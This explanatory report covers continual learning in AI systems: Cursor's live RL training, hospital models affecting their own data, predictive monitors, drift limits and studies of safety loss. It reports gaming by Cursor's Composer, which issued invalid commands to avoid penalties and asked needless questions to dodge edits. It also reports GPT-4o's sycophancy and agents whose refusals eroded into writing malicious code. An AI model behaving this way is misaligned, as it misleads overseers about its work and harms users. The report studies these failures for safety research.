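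Together these studies are good evidence against leaving a narrow prediction model unchanged for years. They are less informative about general-purpose language models. A bed forecast has one correct answer, which the hospital learns soon afterwards, whereas a coding assistant does thousands of different tasks and some of its mistakes take months to discover.

### Learning from outcomes the model has changed

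In the hospital simulations, nobody acted on the forecasts, so the models could not affect the records that later models learned from. In practice, hospitals use risk models to change what happens to patients, which can also change those records.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the use of models that predict kidney injury and death. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, according to *How does predictive AI impact healthcare*. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that using the models could worsen both their own later predictions and those of other models.

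A successful model can distort its own training data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a warning sign, and half of those 200 will suffer kidney injury without early treatment. A model learns this from old records and alerts doctors whenever a patient's risk is above 20%. The doctors treat all 200 patients, which reduces the number of injuries from 100 to 20.

The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, which show that just 10% of patients with the sign were injured. The new model therefore rates them as low risk and sends no alerts. The doctors stop treating them early, and injuries go back up to 100. If the hospital had kept the original model, injuries would have stayed at 20.

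Separate testing before release might not catch this error. If the test records come from the same period, they also show a 10% injury rate, so the new model's predictions look accurate. The problem therefore affects scheduled retraining as well as continual learning. The hospital can correct it only if the records show which patients were treated because of an alert. According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommended that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by a model's predictions.

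Even with such records, the correction is difficult. Leaving the treated patients out of the training data would remove most of those at high risk. The hospital could withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients to measure the untreated risk, but that would expose them to an injury the hospital knew how to prevent.

Reinforcement learning could in principle avoid the mistake, because its reward would depend on the number of injuries after each choice. A system that had tried both choices would learn that alerts led to 20 injuries and silence led to 100, but it would have to withhold alerts from some patients to find this out. Behdin and colleagues give the effect of a system's own actions as one reason for continual learning, but this effect is also one way that careless learning can go wrong.

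### How Cursor trains on its users' responses

Cursor, which makes programming tools, has described how it trains language models on live use. It started with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave Cursor a large record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

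Too many poor suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted Tab to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will make suggestions only above that threshold. The real reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion.

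To adjust the weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. The direction of the adjustment is

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

where J is the average reward, θ stands for the weights, s is the state of the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes it, and R is the resulting reward. E means an average over many requests. The calculation works only if the suggestions came from the model with its current weights. After each adjustment Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and collect new responses before it can take another step. For Tab this took between one and a half and two hours.

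The training method therefore required the short cycle. Programmers' habits and software libraries do change, but Cursor's release schedule is not evidence that they change every two hours.

Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions and programmers would accept about 38% of them, or about 30. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. On these figures, Tab mainly learned to leave out unwanted suggestions while making about as many useful ones as before.

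Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that can carry out longer programming tasks, read files and run commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulated programming environments reproduce the computer well but not the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

Each cycle starts with a deployed checkpoint. Cursor's software records how users respond to this checkpoint, collecting billions of tokens of interaction, and converts their responses into rewards. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, which produces a new checkpoint. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the next cycle begins.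 Each cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions at the same time. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor took these measurements itself and does not report the number of users, the margin of error, or exactly which version served as the baseline. The results suggest a modest improvement, but outsiders cannot check how much of it came from learning on live sessions.

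### Two ways Composer gained reward without helping

Cursor also reported two cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Composer uses tools by issuing commands in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the command was invalid. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. A task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while a discarded example contributes 0, so an invalid command gives the better result. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

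The other case was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to limit its questions. The share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

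Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores responses. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who want to finish their work will be dissatisfied. In their view, each attempted hack therefore helps the company find a flaw in its training system.

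The broken commands fit this argument poorly because Cursor was discarding the cases in which they occurred, though users may well have disliked them. Dissatisfaction can correct a model only if the company records it and counts it in the reward. Cursor says it discovered the excessive questions through monitoring, and it does not mention its pre-release tests in connection with either fault. An assistant that asks one question too many may look careful in any single conversation, so the fault becomes clear only in the trend over thousands of conversations.

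### Automatic learning or frequent releases

Evidence that systems need updating doesn't show that they should update themselves, because a developer could instead retrain them often and test each version separately. Cursor's practice falls between these two approaches. Its models learn from use in a nearly continuous cycle, but each checkpoint must pass a set of tests before it reaches users.

Frequent releases can sometimes provide most of the benefit, judging by the figures from the children's hospital. Weekly retraining there cut the average error by 5.12 beds a day compared with never retraining. Monthly retraining cut it by 4.96, or 97% as much, with a quarter of the computing. Updating after every patient might have reduced the error further, but Williams and colleagues did not test it. A full retraining took only about five minutes on their equipment, so computing time would not have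 stopped a hospital from retraining daily and testing the result.

The benefit of continuous learning depends on how fast the environment changes. Suppose a model loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy a day and each retraining restores it completely. Releasing every 30 days leaves the model 1.5 points below its best on average, while releasing daily leaves it 0.05 points below. If testing takes a day, each daily release is already a day out of date, and the average loss rises to 0.15 points. A perfect continuous learner could therefore improve on daily tested releases by at most 0.15 points. But if the model lost 0.1 points every minute, it would be almost useless before a day's testing finished. Lyft's matching problem is closer to this second case, because each decision immediately changes where the drivers are.

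The closest thing to a direct comparison is a single-author preprint, *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026). Dasari ran 3,933 simulations on artificial data, records of attacks on computer networks and records of loan defaults. In some runs the model updated its weights after every example, while in others it stayed frozen between full retrainings. Dasari also varied what triggered a retraining, how many retrainings the budget allowed and how long each retrained model took to enter service.

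When the model learned from every example, adding full retrainings made no practically significant difference in any of 54 comparisons. When it stayed frozen between retrainings, the choice of retraining policy changed accuracy after the data shifted by 15 to 55 percentage points. If the change was sudden or gradual, retraining on a fixed schedule beat the two policies that waited for signs of trouble. Waiting worked better only when the data switched back and forth between two patterns. One of the waiting policies often used up its retraining budget on random fluctuations before the real change arrived.

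This supports continuous learning, but for a much simpler system than CodeBot. Dasari used a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs to reach a decision, and it received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. The frozen model could be retrained at most 20 times, or once every 500 examples on the artificial data, so the comparison did not include very frequent releases. The only outcome measured was accuracy on a single task, and a linear model that sorts loans does not refuse requests, so the study could not test whether continuous learning weakens refusals.

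Other studies show that more learning usually helps, but the method matters. *AdaptLSTM* (2026) forecasts demand for cloud computing. Updating the forecasting model at every opportunity reduced its error by 5.50% compared with leaving it unchanged. Updating it only when the software detected a change reduced the error by 3.10%, at a fifth of the cost. In *Adapting to Change* (2025), a study of models that predict temperatures in buildings, methods that learned mainly from new data improved little over the years, including elastic weight consolidation, which restrains changes to important weights. Models retrained on all the data collected so far improved much more. However, the buildings' behaviour had not changed, which favours methods that keep old data.

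In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) built a system that first tries each retrained model on part of the live traffic and restores the old one if the new one does worse. They scored it on 13 data streams by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and restorations. When one retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full system beat three simpler policies on four streams, but only within a limited range.

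Their score treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is reasonable for many forecasts. For CodeBot, it would count a leaked customer database the same as a badly named variable. By this score, a trial stage that stopped one leak but delayed a hundred small improvements would look like a waste.

Automated retraining can also include testing. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes factory software that checks every week whether its models need retraining. Worse performance, replaced equipment or enough new data can trigger retraining. The software trains several candidates, tests each on past data and puts forward only the best. The system decides when to learn, as Behdin and colleagues want, but must still test a new model before using it.

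*Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to when models need retraining and how to do it efficiently. The gap is wider for language models, and there seems to be no published trial that compares continuous learning with frequent, separately tested releases. Cursor could run one with the A/B tests it already uses, giving one group of users a new Composer checkpoint every five hours and another group a thoroughly tested one every week, with both trained on the same amount of live data. To be useful, the comparison would have to count the tasks each version newly gets wrong and the edits users keep.

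## The case for evaluating how a system changes

Cursor can test each new checkpoint because all its users share one model. If CodeBot instead learned separately for each of a million programmers, it would soon have a million versions, all changing every day. No developer could run a full set of safety tests on every version after every change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a system's trajectory, the course its behaviour takes as it gains experience. Before release, evaluators would simulate many possible histories of use and measure how the system's behaviour changes in each. After release, software would forecast how the behaviour of each deployed copy will change. They argue for this line of research in a position paper and report no experiments of their own.

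### Simulated histories

Evaluators first need something they can track. A system's full internal state may include billions of weights, few of which correspond to anything a user would recognise. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead use a behavioural profile, a short list of scores for what the system can do and what it tends to do. They compare these scores to personality traits, which let psychologists describe people without listing everything that has happened to them. CodeBot's profile might include the share of its code that works, the share of malware requests it refuses and how often it asks before deleting a file.

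The profile doesn't cover individual facts, such as a stored password, or the system's tools and permissions. CodeBot can do more harm if an administrator gives it access to customers' payment records, even though all its scores stay the same.

The simulations would run in a closed test environment, or sandbox. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, including hostile ones, or use software that imitates users and reacts to CodeBot's answers. They could also let an agent choose its own next task. Feedback might come from fixed rules, simulated users or the system's own review of its work.

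Suppose the evaluators run 500 copies of CodeBot through 200 sessions each. After every 20 sessions, they pause learning and give each copy 1,000 test questions, so that the copies learn nothing from the tests. This produces five million answers, which show how each copy changed over time. The evaluators can then estimate how often ordinary use makes CodeBot unsafe, and how much effort an attacker would need to make it unsafe.

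These estimates depend on how realistic the simulated users are, and users are hard to simulate, which is why Cursor trains on live sessions. The estimates would also be misleading if CodeBot recognised the sandbox and behaved differently there.

### Training the monitor

The simulated histories also provide training data for the forecasting software, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call a predictive monitor. Each training example consists of the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor learns to predict the profile from the state and the interactions. One example might contain CodeBot's memory and weights after session 40, the text of sessions 41 to 60 and a refusal rate of 97% after session 60.

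Evaluators would keep some histories out of training and use them to check the monitor's forecasts, which should be calibrated. For example, among cases where the monitor gives a 10% chance that the refusal rate will fall below 95%, the rate should do so in about one in ten.

Forecasting is harder after release because nobody knows what a user will ask in the next 20 sessions. The monitor has to consider a range of likely requests, and CodeBot's own answers will influence some of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to raise an alarm when its forecasts become less certain or when a series of inputs looks like an attack.

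Developers already use filters to block harmful outputs, but they calibrate the filters on the released version of the system. A filter may miss a kind of harm that the system learns later, or catch it only once the system is already producing it. A forecast would give the developer time to intervene before that happens. Pacchiardi and colleagues would keep the filters, along with memory that people can read and channels for reporting problems.

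### Small differences that grow

A forecast is possible only if similar systems with similar experiences go on to behave similarly. If the system is chaotic, tiny differences between two copies of it grow until the copies no longer behave alike.

Suppose a score x between 0 and 1 measures how cautious CodeBot is, and each day's learning changes it to 4x(1 − x). One copy starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301. After two days they are still close, at 0.538 and 0.533. After eight days they are at 0.45 and 0.72, although both followed the same rule and nothing random happened.

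In such a system, an initial gap δ₀ grows at first to roughly

δ₀ · e^(λt)

after t steps, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. More precise measurement then helps surprisingly little. If the gap doubles every ten sessions, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 100 sessions, because ten doublings multiply the gap by about a thousand. Weather forecasters face this limit even though they understand the underlying physics well.

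Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible at every level of continual learning, from long conversations to changing weights, because each involves complicated calculations in which effects are not proportional to causes. They don't show that any deployed system is chaotic. Even if one is, short-term forecasts may still be useful, as they are for the weather.

### End states that testing misses

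A system may also settle into one of several end states, which mathematicians call attractors, depending on where it starts. Suppose CodeBot consults its stored notes when it decides whether to help with a doubtful request, and then saves a note of its decision. If most of the notes record refusals, it refuses more often and adds more notes of that kind, while a majority of notes about helping makes it steadily more willing to help. Its memory will eventually consist almost entirely of one kind of note.

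If evaluators start all 500 simulated histories with mostly refusals, every history ends safely and the tests don't reveal that CodeBot can also become permissive. After release, an attacker might only need to send enough messages to make CodeBot permissive, and it would stay that way after the attacker left. Ordinary users could strengthen the effect by rewarding the more permissive answers.

A single example can prove that either problem exists. If two almost identical copies receive the same inputs and the same random draws but end up behaving very differently, the system is sensitive to small differences. If one history settles into a new pattern of behaviour, the earlier tests missed an end state. But no finite number of good results can prove that a problem is absent, because an untested history might still reveal it. Ruling it out would take a mathematical argument about the update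 rule that covers every state the system could reach.

Testing can still put an upper bound on how common bad outcomes are. If 300 randomly chosen histories all end safely, evaluators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such histories end badly, provided the simulations resemble real use. With a million users, though, 1% is 10,000 people. The bound also gives little assurance against attackers, who will deliberately search for the histories that end badly.

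### Repeated retraining

Some systems that change repeatedly are easy to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studied models that affect the outcomes they predict, as the kidney injury model in the previous section does. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

Suppose a film service predicts how many thousand people will watch a film next week, and promotes the film more if the prediction is high. Ten thousand people would watch without promotion, and each predicted viewer brings in e extra viewers. The service uses each week's actual audience as its next prediction, so

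next prediction = 10 + e × last prediction

| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With e = 0.5, the predictions approach 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. A prediction of 20 produces an audience of 20, so further retraining changes nothing. With e = 1.2, the predictions grow without limit, although a real service would eventually run out of viewers.

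The starting point also matters less and less when e is 0.5. If a second copy of the service starts at 8 instead of 0, the gap between the two copies shrinks from 8 to 4, then to 2 and then to 1. When e is 1.2, the gap grows by a fifth each time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Let ε measure how strongly a change in the model can change the data it later receives. According to a survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is certain to approach a single stable point if

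ε < γ/β

where γ is the minimum curvature of the model's error function and β measures how quickly the slope of that function can change. If the film service measures squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is simply that e must be less than 1. If the error function is not curved or smooth enough, or the data react too strongly, retraining may never settle.

The kidney injury model does not meet the condition, because a tiny change in its risk estimate near the alert threshold can switch early treatment on or off for all 200 patients. Each retraining would reverse the effect of the last, so the model would never stabilise.

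A stable point is not necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the model's prediction. Suppose the chance is 60% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. Retraining settles at a prediction of 62.5%, which matches the coin's actual chance of heads. A prediction of 66.7% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, but it gives a slightly lower average squared error because it makes the coin a little easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and best points are close together under certain conditions.

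Retraining on older data as well can help a model settle. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that this works for a wider range of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. For example, suppose a forecast of x cars on a road puts some drivers off, so that 100 − 1.2x cars appear. Starting from a forecast of 40, retraining on the latest count gives forecasts of 52, 37.6, 54.9 and 34.1, which swing more widely each time. If the model instead averages the last two counts once it has them, its forecasts settle near 45.5. However, as with the retrained hospital models in Perth, it responds more slowly to real change.

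These results do not apply directly to CodeBot, because the error functions of large neural networks lack the simple curved shape that the original theorem requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to neural network classifiers by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. A general-purpose assistant, whose answers influence what millions of people ask next, is much harder to analyse.

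### Designing systems that change predictably

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers build systems whose changes are easier to forecast. One of their proposals is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when both receive the same input. If f(z) is the state after an update from state z, the rule requires

distance between f(z) and f(z′) ≤ c × distance between z and z′

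for some c below 1. The film service with e = 0.5 meets this condition with c = 0.5. A contractive rule removes both obstacles, since small differences shrink and two copies that receive the same inputs can't settle into different end states.

The drawback is that such a system gradually forgets. With c = 0.5, an experience has less than a thousandth of its original effect after ten more updates. A programmer who told CodeBot about the new storage library would have to keep reminding it. Contraction also makes behaviour predictable but not necessarily good, since a system could reliably become too permissive.

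A developer can instead limit how much experience a system accumulates. If forecasts of CodeBot's behaviour are reliable for 60 sessions, the developer could clear what it has learned or evaluate it again after 60. This works even if the system is chaotic, because learning stops before small differences grow too large. Developers could also add an automatic safeguard that pauses learning, or restores an earlier state, when the monitor can no longer forecast reliably.

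The goals a system sets for itself also matter. An agent that seeks out novelty will explore more of its possible behaviour during testing, but small differences may affect it more. An agent that avoids surprises is steadier, but may get stuck in a bad pattern. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore don't recommend either kind of agent for every case.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and hidden end states, and say that only experiments can settle the question. They also acknowledge that adopting these designs would be voluntary. A company whose customers want an assistant that remembers everything has a commercial reason not to limit its memory.

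### Predicting change within a conversation

The best existing forecast covers change within a single session. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) predicted when a series of examples would make a language model adopt a harmful persona. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of an assistant answering in a persona such as a psychopath. Then they asked the model whether it agreed with a new statement and measured the probability p that it answered in character.

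Their formula for the effect of N examples is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1 − α)

where b is the model's initial tendency, and γ and α determine how quickly the examples change it (γ here has nothing to do with the curvature above). Suppose b = −8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. After 16 examples, the model answers in character about 2% of the time. The figure is 50% after 64 examples and 88% after 100. An evaluator who stopped at 16 would see little to worry about, while the formula gives the switching point in advance:

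N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − α)) = 64

The researchers also used activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity towards or away from a persona. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. Predicted and actual values had a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the switching points.

This is strong evidence that sudden changes can be predictable, but only in a narrow setting. The formula had already been fitted to the same personas, so the correlations do not show how well it would predict a new one. The main experiments used yes-or-no questions and examples that all pointed the same way, whereas a year of ordinary requests to CodeBot would be much more varied. The formula also describes average behaviour better than individual answers.

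### Benchmarks for continual learning

Most other tests measure whether experience makes a system more useful. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives language model systems series of related tasks in six fields, including programming, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one series, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher for using fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the test renames the database's tables, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

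To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 55 with experience and 40 without, out of a possible 100, has achieved 25% of the possible improvement. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context. Stored experience often did harm, because systems kept early mistakes or outdated facts.

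Asawa and colleagues concluded that keeping the full history worked better than dedicated memory tools. The comparison was closer for GPT-5.4, which gained 20.1% with the full history, 20.2% with the Mem0 tool, and less than 10% with two other memory tools. The researchers did not test any system that changed its weights.

The choice of tasks also affects whether a test can detect learning. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) compared ordinary series of tasks with series designed so that earlier solutions would be useful later. Memory designs showed little difference on the ordinary series but differed more clearly on the designed ones. Agents sometimes performed worse when they used their memories on ordinary or unfamiliar tasks.

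*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight ways of updating one small model, Qwen3-8B, including some that change its weights. After each stage of learning, the study tests the model on the tasks from every stage and records the scores in a grid called a forgetting matrix. If CodeBot scored 80% on billing scripts just after learning them and 65% after all later stages, its backward transfer on that task would be −15 points. Forward transfer measures whether earlier learning helps with tasks the model has not yet trained on.

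One test used facts from Wikipedia, some of which had changed between November 2025 and February 2026. With a method called SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though SDFT trains each new version to stay close to the previous one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did better at learning new facts without losing old ones.

The results reversed when the model had to predict share prices from company reports. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while GRPO got worse, probably because the feedback was too noisy. No method did best on everything. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

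None of these four projects measures safety and gains together.

| Work | What changes | Measures gains from experience? | Measures safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Context and internal activity | No | Yes, agreement with harmful personas |
| Asawa and colleagues | Context and stored memory | Yes | No |
| Shu and colleagues | Stored memory | Yes | None reported |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Prompts, weights and compressed context | Yes | No |

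Other recent benchmarks also focus on performance. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) scores agents by their success rate on 268 tasks, and *ContinualSkillBench* uses five series of 100 connected subtasks to test whether agents improve.

Evaluators could measure safety with the existing method by adding requests for malware to the forgetting matrix and recording the refusal rate after every stage, next to the scores for useful work. This would show whether the learning methods that learn fastest also reduce refusals the most.

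Checking old behaviour may help a system improve. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) reports that repeated improvements to an agent accumulated only when the process included checks for regressions. The report, from the company RELAI, concerns performance on command-line tasks, so it does not show that safety checks would have the same effect.

### Drift limits

In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests two further safeguards that do not depend on long-range forecasts. One is a limit on how far a deployed model may move from the version that evaluators tested. A model that exceeded this limit would automatically have to be evaluated again.

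Deciding how to measure a system's change is difficult. A developer can easily calculate how much the weights have changed, but a small change may remove an important refusal while a larger one does no harm. Comparing answers is more informative, but an overall average can hide the changes that matter most. Suppose a developer tests CodeBot with 1,000 requests, 20 of them for malware, and allows up to 5% of its answers to change. CodeBot could start complying with all 20 malware requests and stay within the limit, because that changes only 2% of its answers. Refusals therefore need a separate, stricter limit.

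To prevent bio-creep, the developer must also measure the distance from the original version, not just from the last one approved.

Developers could try a simple drift limit now, since comparing two versions' answers is routine, but they lack evidence about how much change is safe. Barez says that limits on drift and triggers for new evaluations do not yet exist in mature form. The same is true of his proposal to store safety behaviour in a part of the model that learning cannot alter.

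### Checks inside the model

Barez's other safeguard uses interpretability, the study of how a model's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. He compares it to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine rebuilds itself. Suppose researchers had identified 50 internal features that make CodeBot refuse harmful requests. They could check those features after each batch of updates, which might take much less work than testing thousands of prompts.

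Such a check might also give earlier warning. Suppose CodeBot refuses whenever an internal danger signal exceeds 1, and malware requests used to produce a signal of 3. If learning reduces that signal to 1.2, CodeBot still passes every refusal test, but its safety margin has shrunk from 2 to 0.2.

The check could also give false reassurance. CodeBot might learn to treat some malware requests as harmless, in which case the features would survive but never become active. The check could also raise a false alarm if learning moved the same function to another part of the network. Researchers would need to confirm that changes in the features predicted changes in behaviour.

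This approach is further from practical use than drift limits. Current interpretability methods mostly describe a model that stays the same, and Barez says there are no mature methods for following a mechanism through many updates. The tools would also have to be automatic and use little enough compute to run continuously. He calls the whole problem "a research gap".

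## Whether learning from use weakens safety behaviour

In Barez's thought experiment, CodeBot gradually stops refusing requests for malware because users object when it refuses. Experiments on real models have also found losses of safety behaviour, and they suggest at least four causes. New training can weaken the effects of earlier safety training on the weights. If developers reward a model for pleasing its users, it may learn to agree with them when it shouldn't. A system with memory can repeat past mistakes that seemed to work. Training on one narrow habit can also change how a model behaves in other situations. A developer needs to know which of these is at work, because deleting a bad record from memory won't repair the weights and retraining the model won't remove the record.

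Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the widest set of experiments in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which studied agents that change themselves as they work, without a person approving each change. They tested four parts of an agent separately: its model's weights, its memory, the tools it writes or downloads, and its workflow (the steps it follows and how it combines their results).

### Forgetting safety training

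Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Qi and colleagues first showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, expect continual learning to carry the same risk, which they call "accidental unlearning of safety training". They argue for this but did not measure it.

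Shao and colleagues measured something close to this. They studied models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and the model earns rewards for setting tasks it can learn from and for solving them. The training uses no data from users or other outside sources. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests before and after this training. The last column instead shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

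| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | Not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | Not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

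Safety declined in all 14 comparisons, although the self-made tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Some of the declines were small. HarmBench has 400 requests, so a fall of 4.5 points means 18 more unsafe replies. That could be luck in a single comparison, but it is hard to dismiss when every other result agrees. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

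The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and one afterwards. Greater capability can make a model look less safe, because the model succeeds at harmful tasks it used to get wrong, but it cannot explain the results in the last column, which counts refusals.

However, even before the training, these models gave unsafe replies to at least 29% of the HarmBench requests, so they may have had a weaker tendency to refuse than a commercial assistant has.

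Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses new practice tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. The figure rose from 18.2% to 71.4% in cases with phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in cases with CAPTCHAs. The trained agent carried out some harmful instructions that the original had refused, and clicked on phishing sites that the original had avoided.

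### Rewards based on users' approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but had not considered carefully enough how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

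OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models by scoring their replies on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

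A small shift in the balance between signals can reverse which reply wins. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 + 0.4w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.9w

Training favours the honest reply as long as w is below 0.6. Above that, it favours flattery, even though nobody has removed the main signal or decided that the model should flatter.

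Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which put prepared questions to the model. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In A/B tests with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results from users more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

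The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault because they partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward. A model that had learned to earn good ratings would therefore do well in the tests. The reward for Cursor's Composer, which was based on how users responded, had a similar weakness, as the model learned to avoid penalties by asking extra questions.

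By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

This update was an ordinary release that people had tested and approved, so it is not an example of weight learning. It is still strong evidence about the reward, because CodeBot's developer uses much the same signal when it trains on accepted and rejected suggestions. The update also went wrong despite human checks between training and release, and a fully automatic process might lack those checks.

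### Memories that reinforce earlier conduct

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, SE-Agent, work on a set of software problems over three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and produced working malicious code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. The remaining quarter of requests led to neither outcome, so harm increased less than the fall in refusals suggests.

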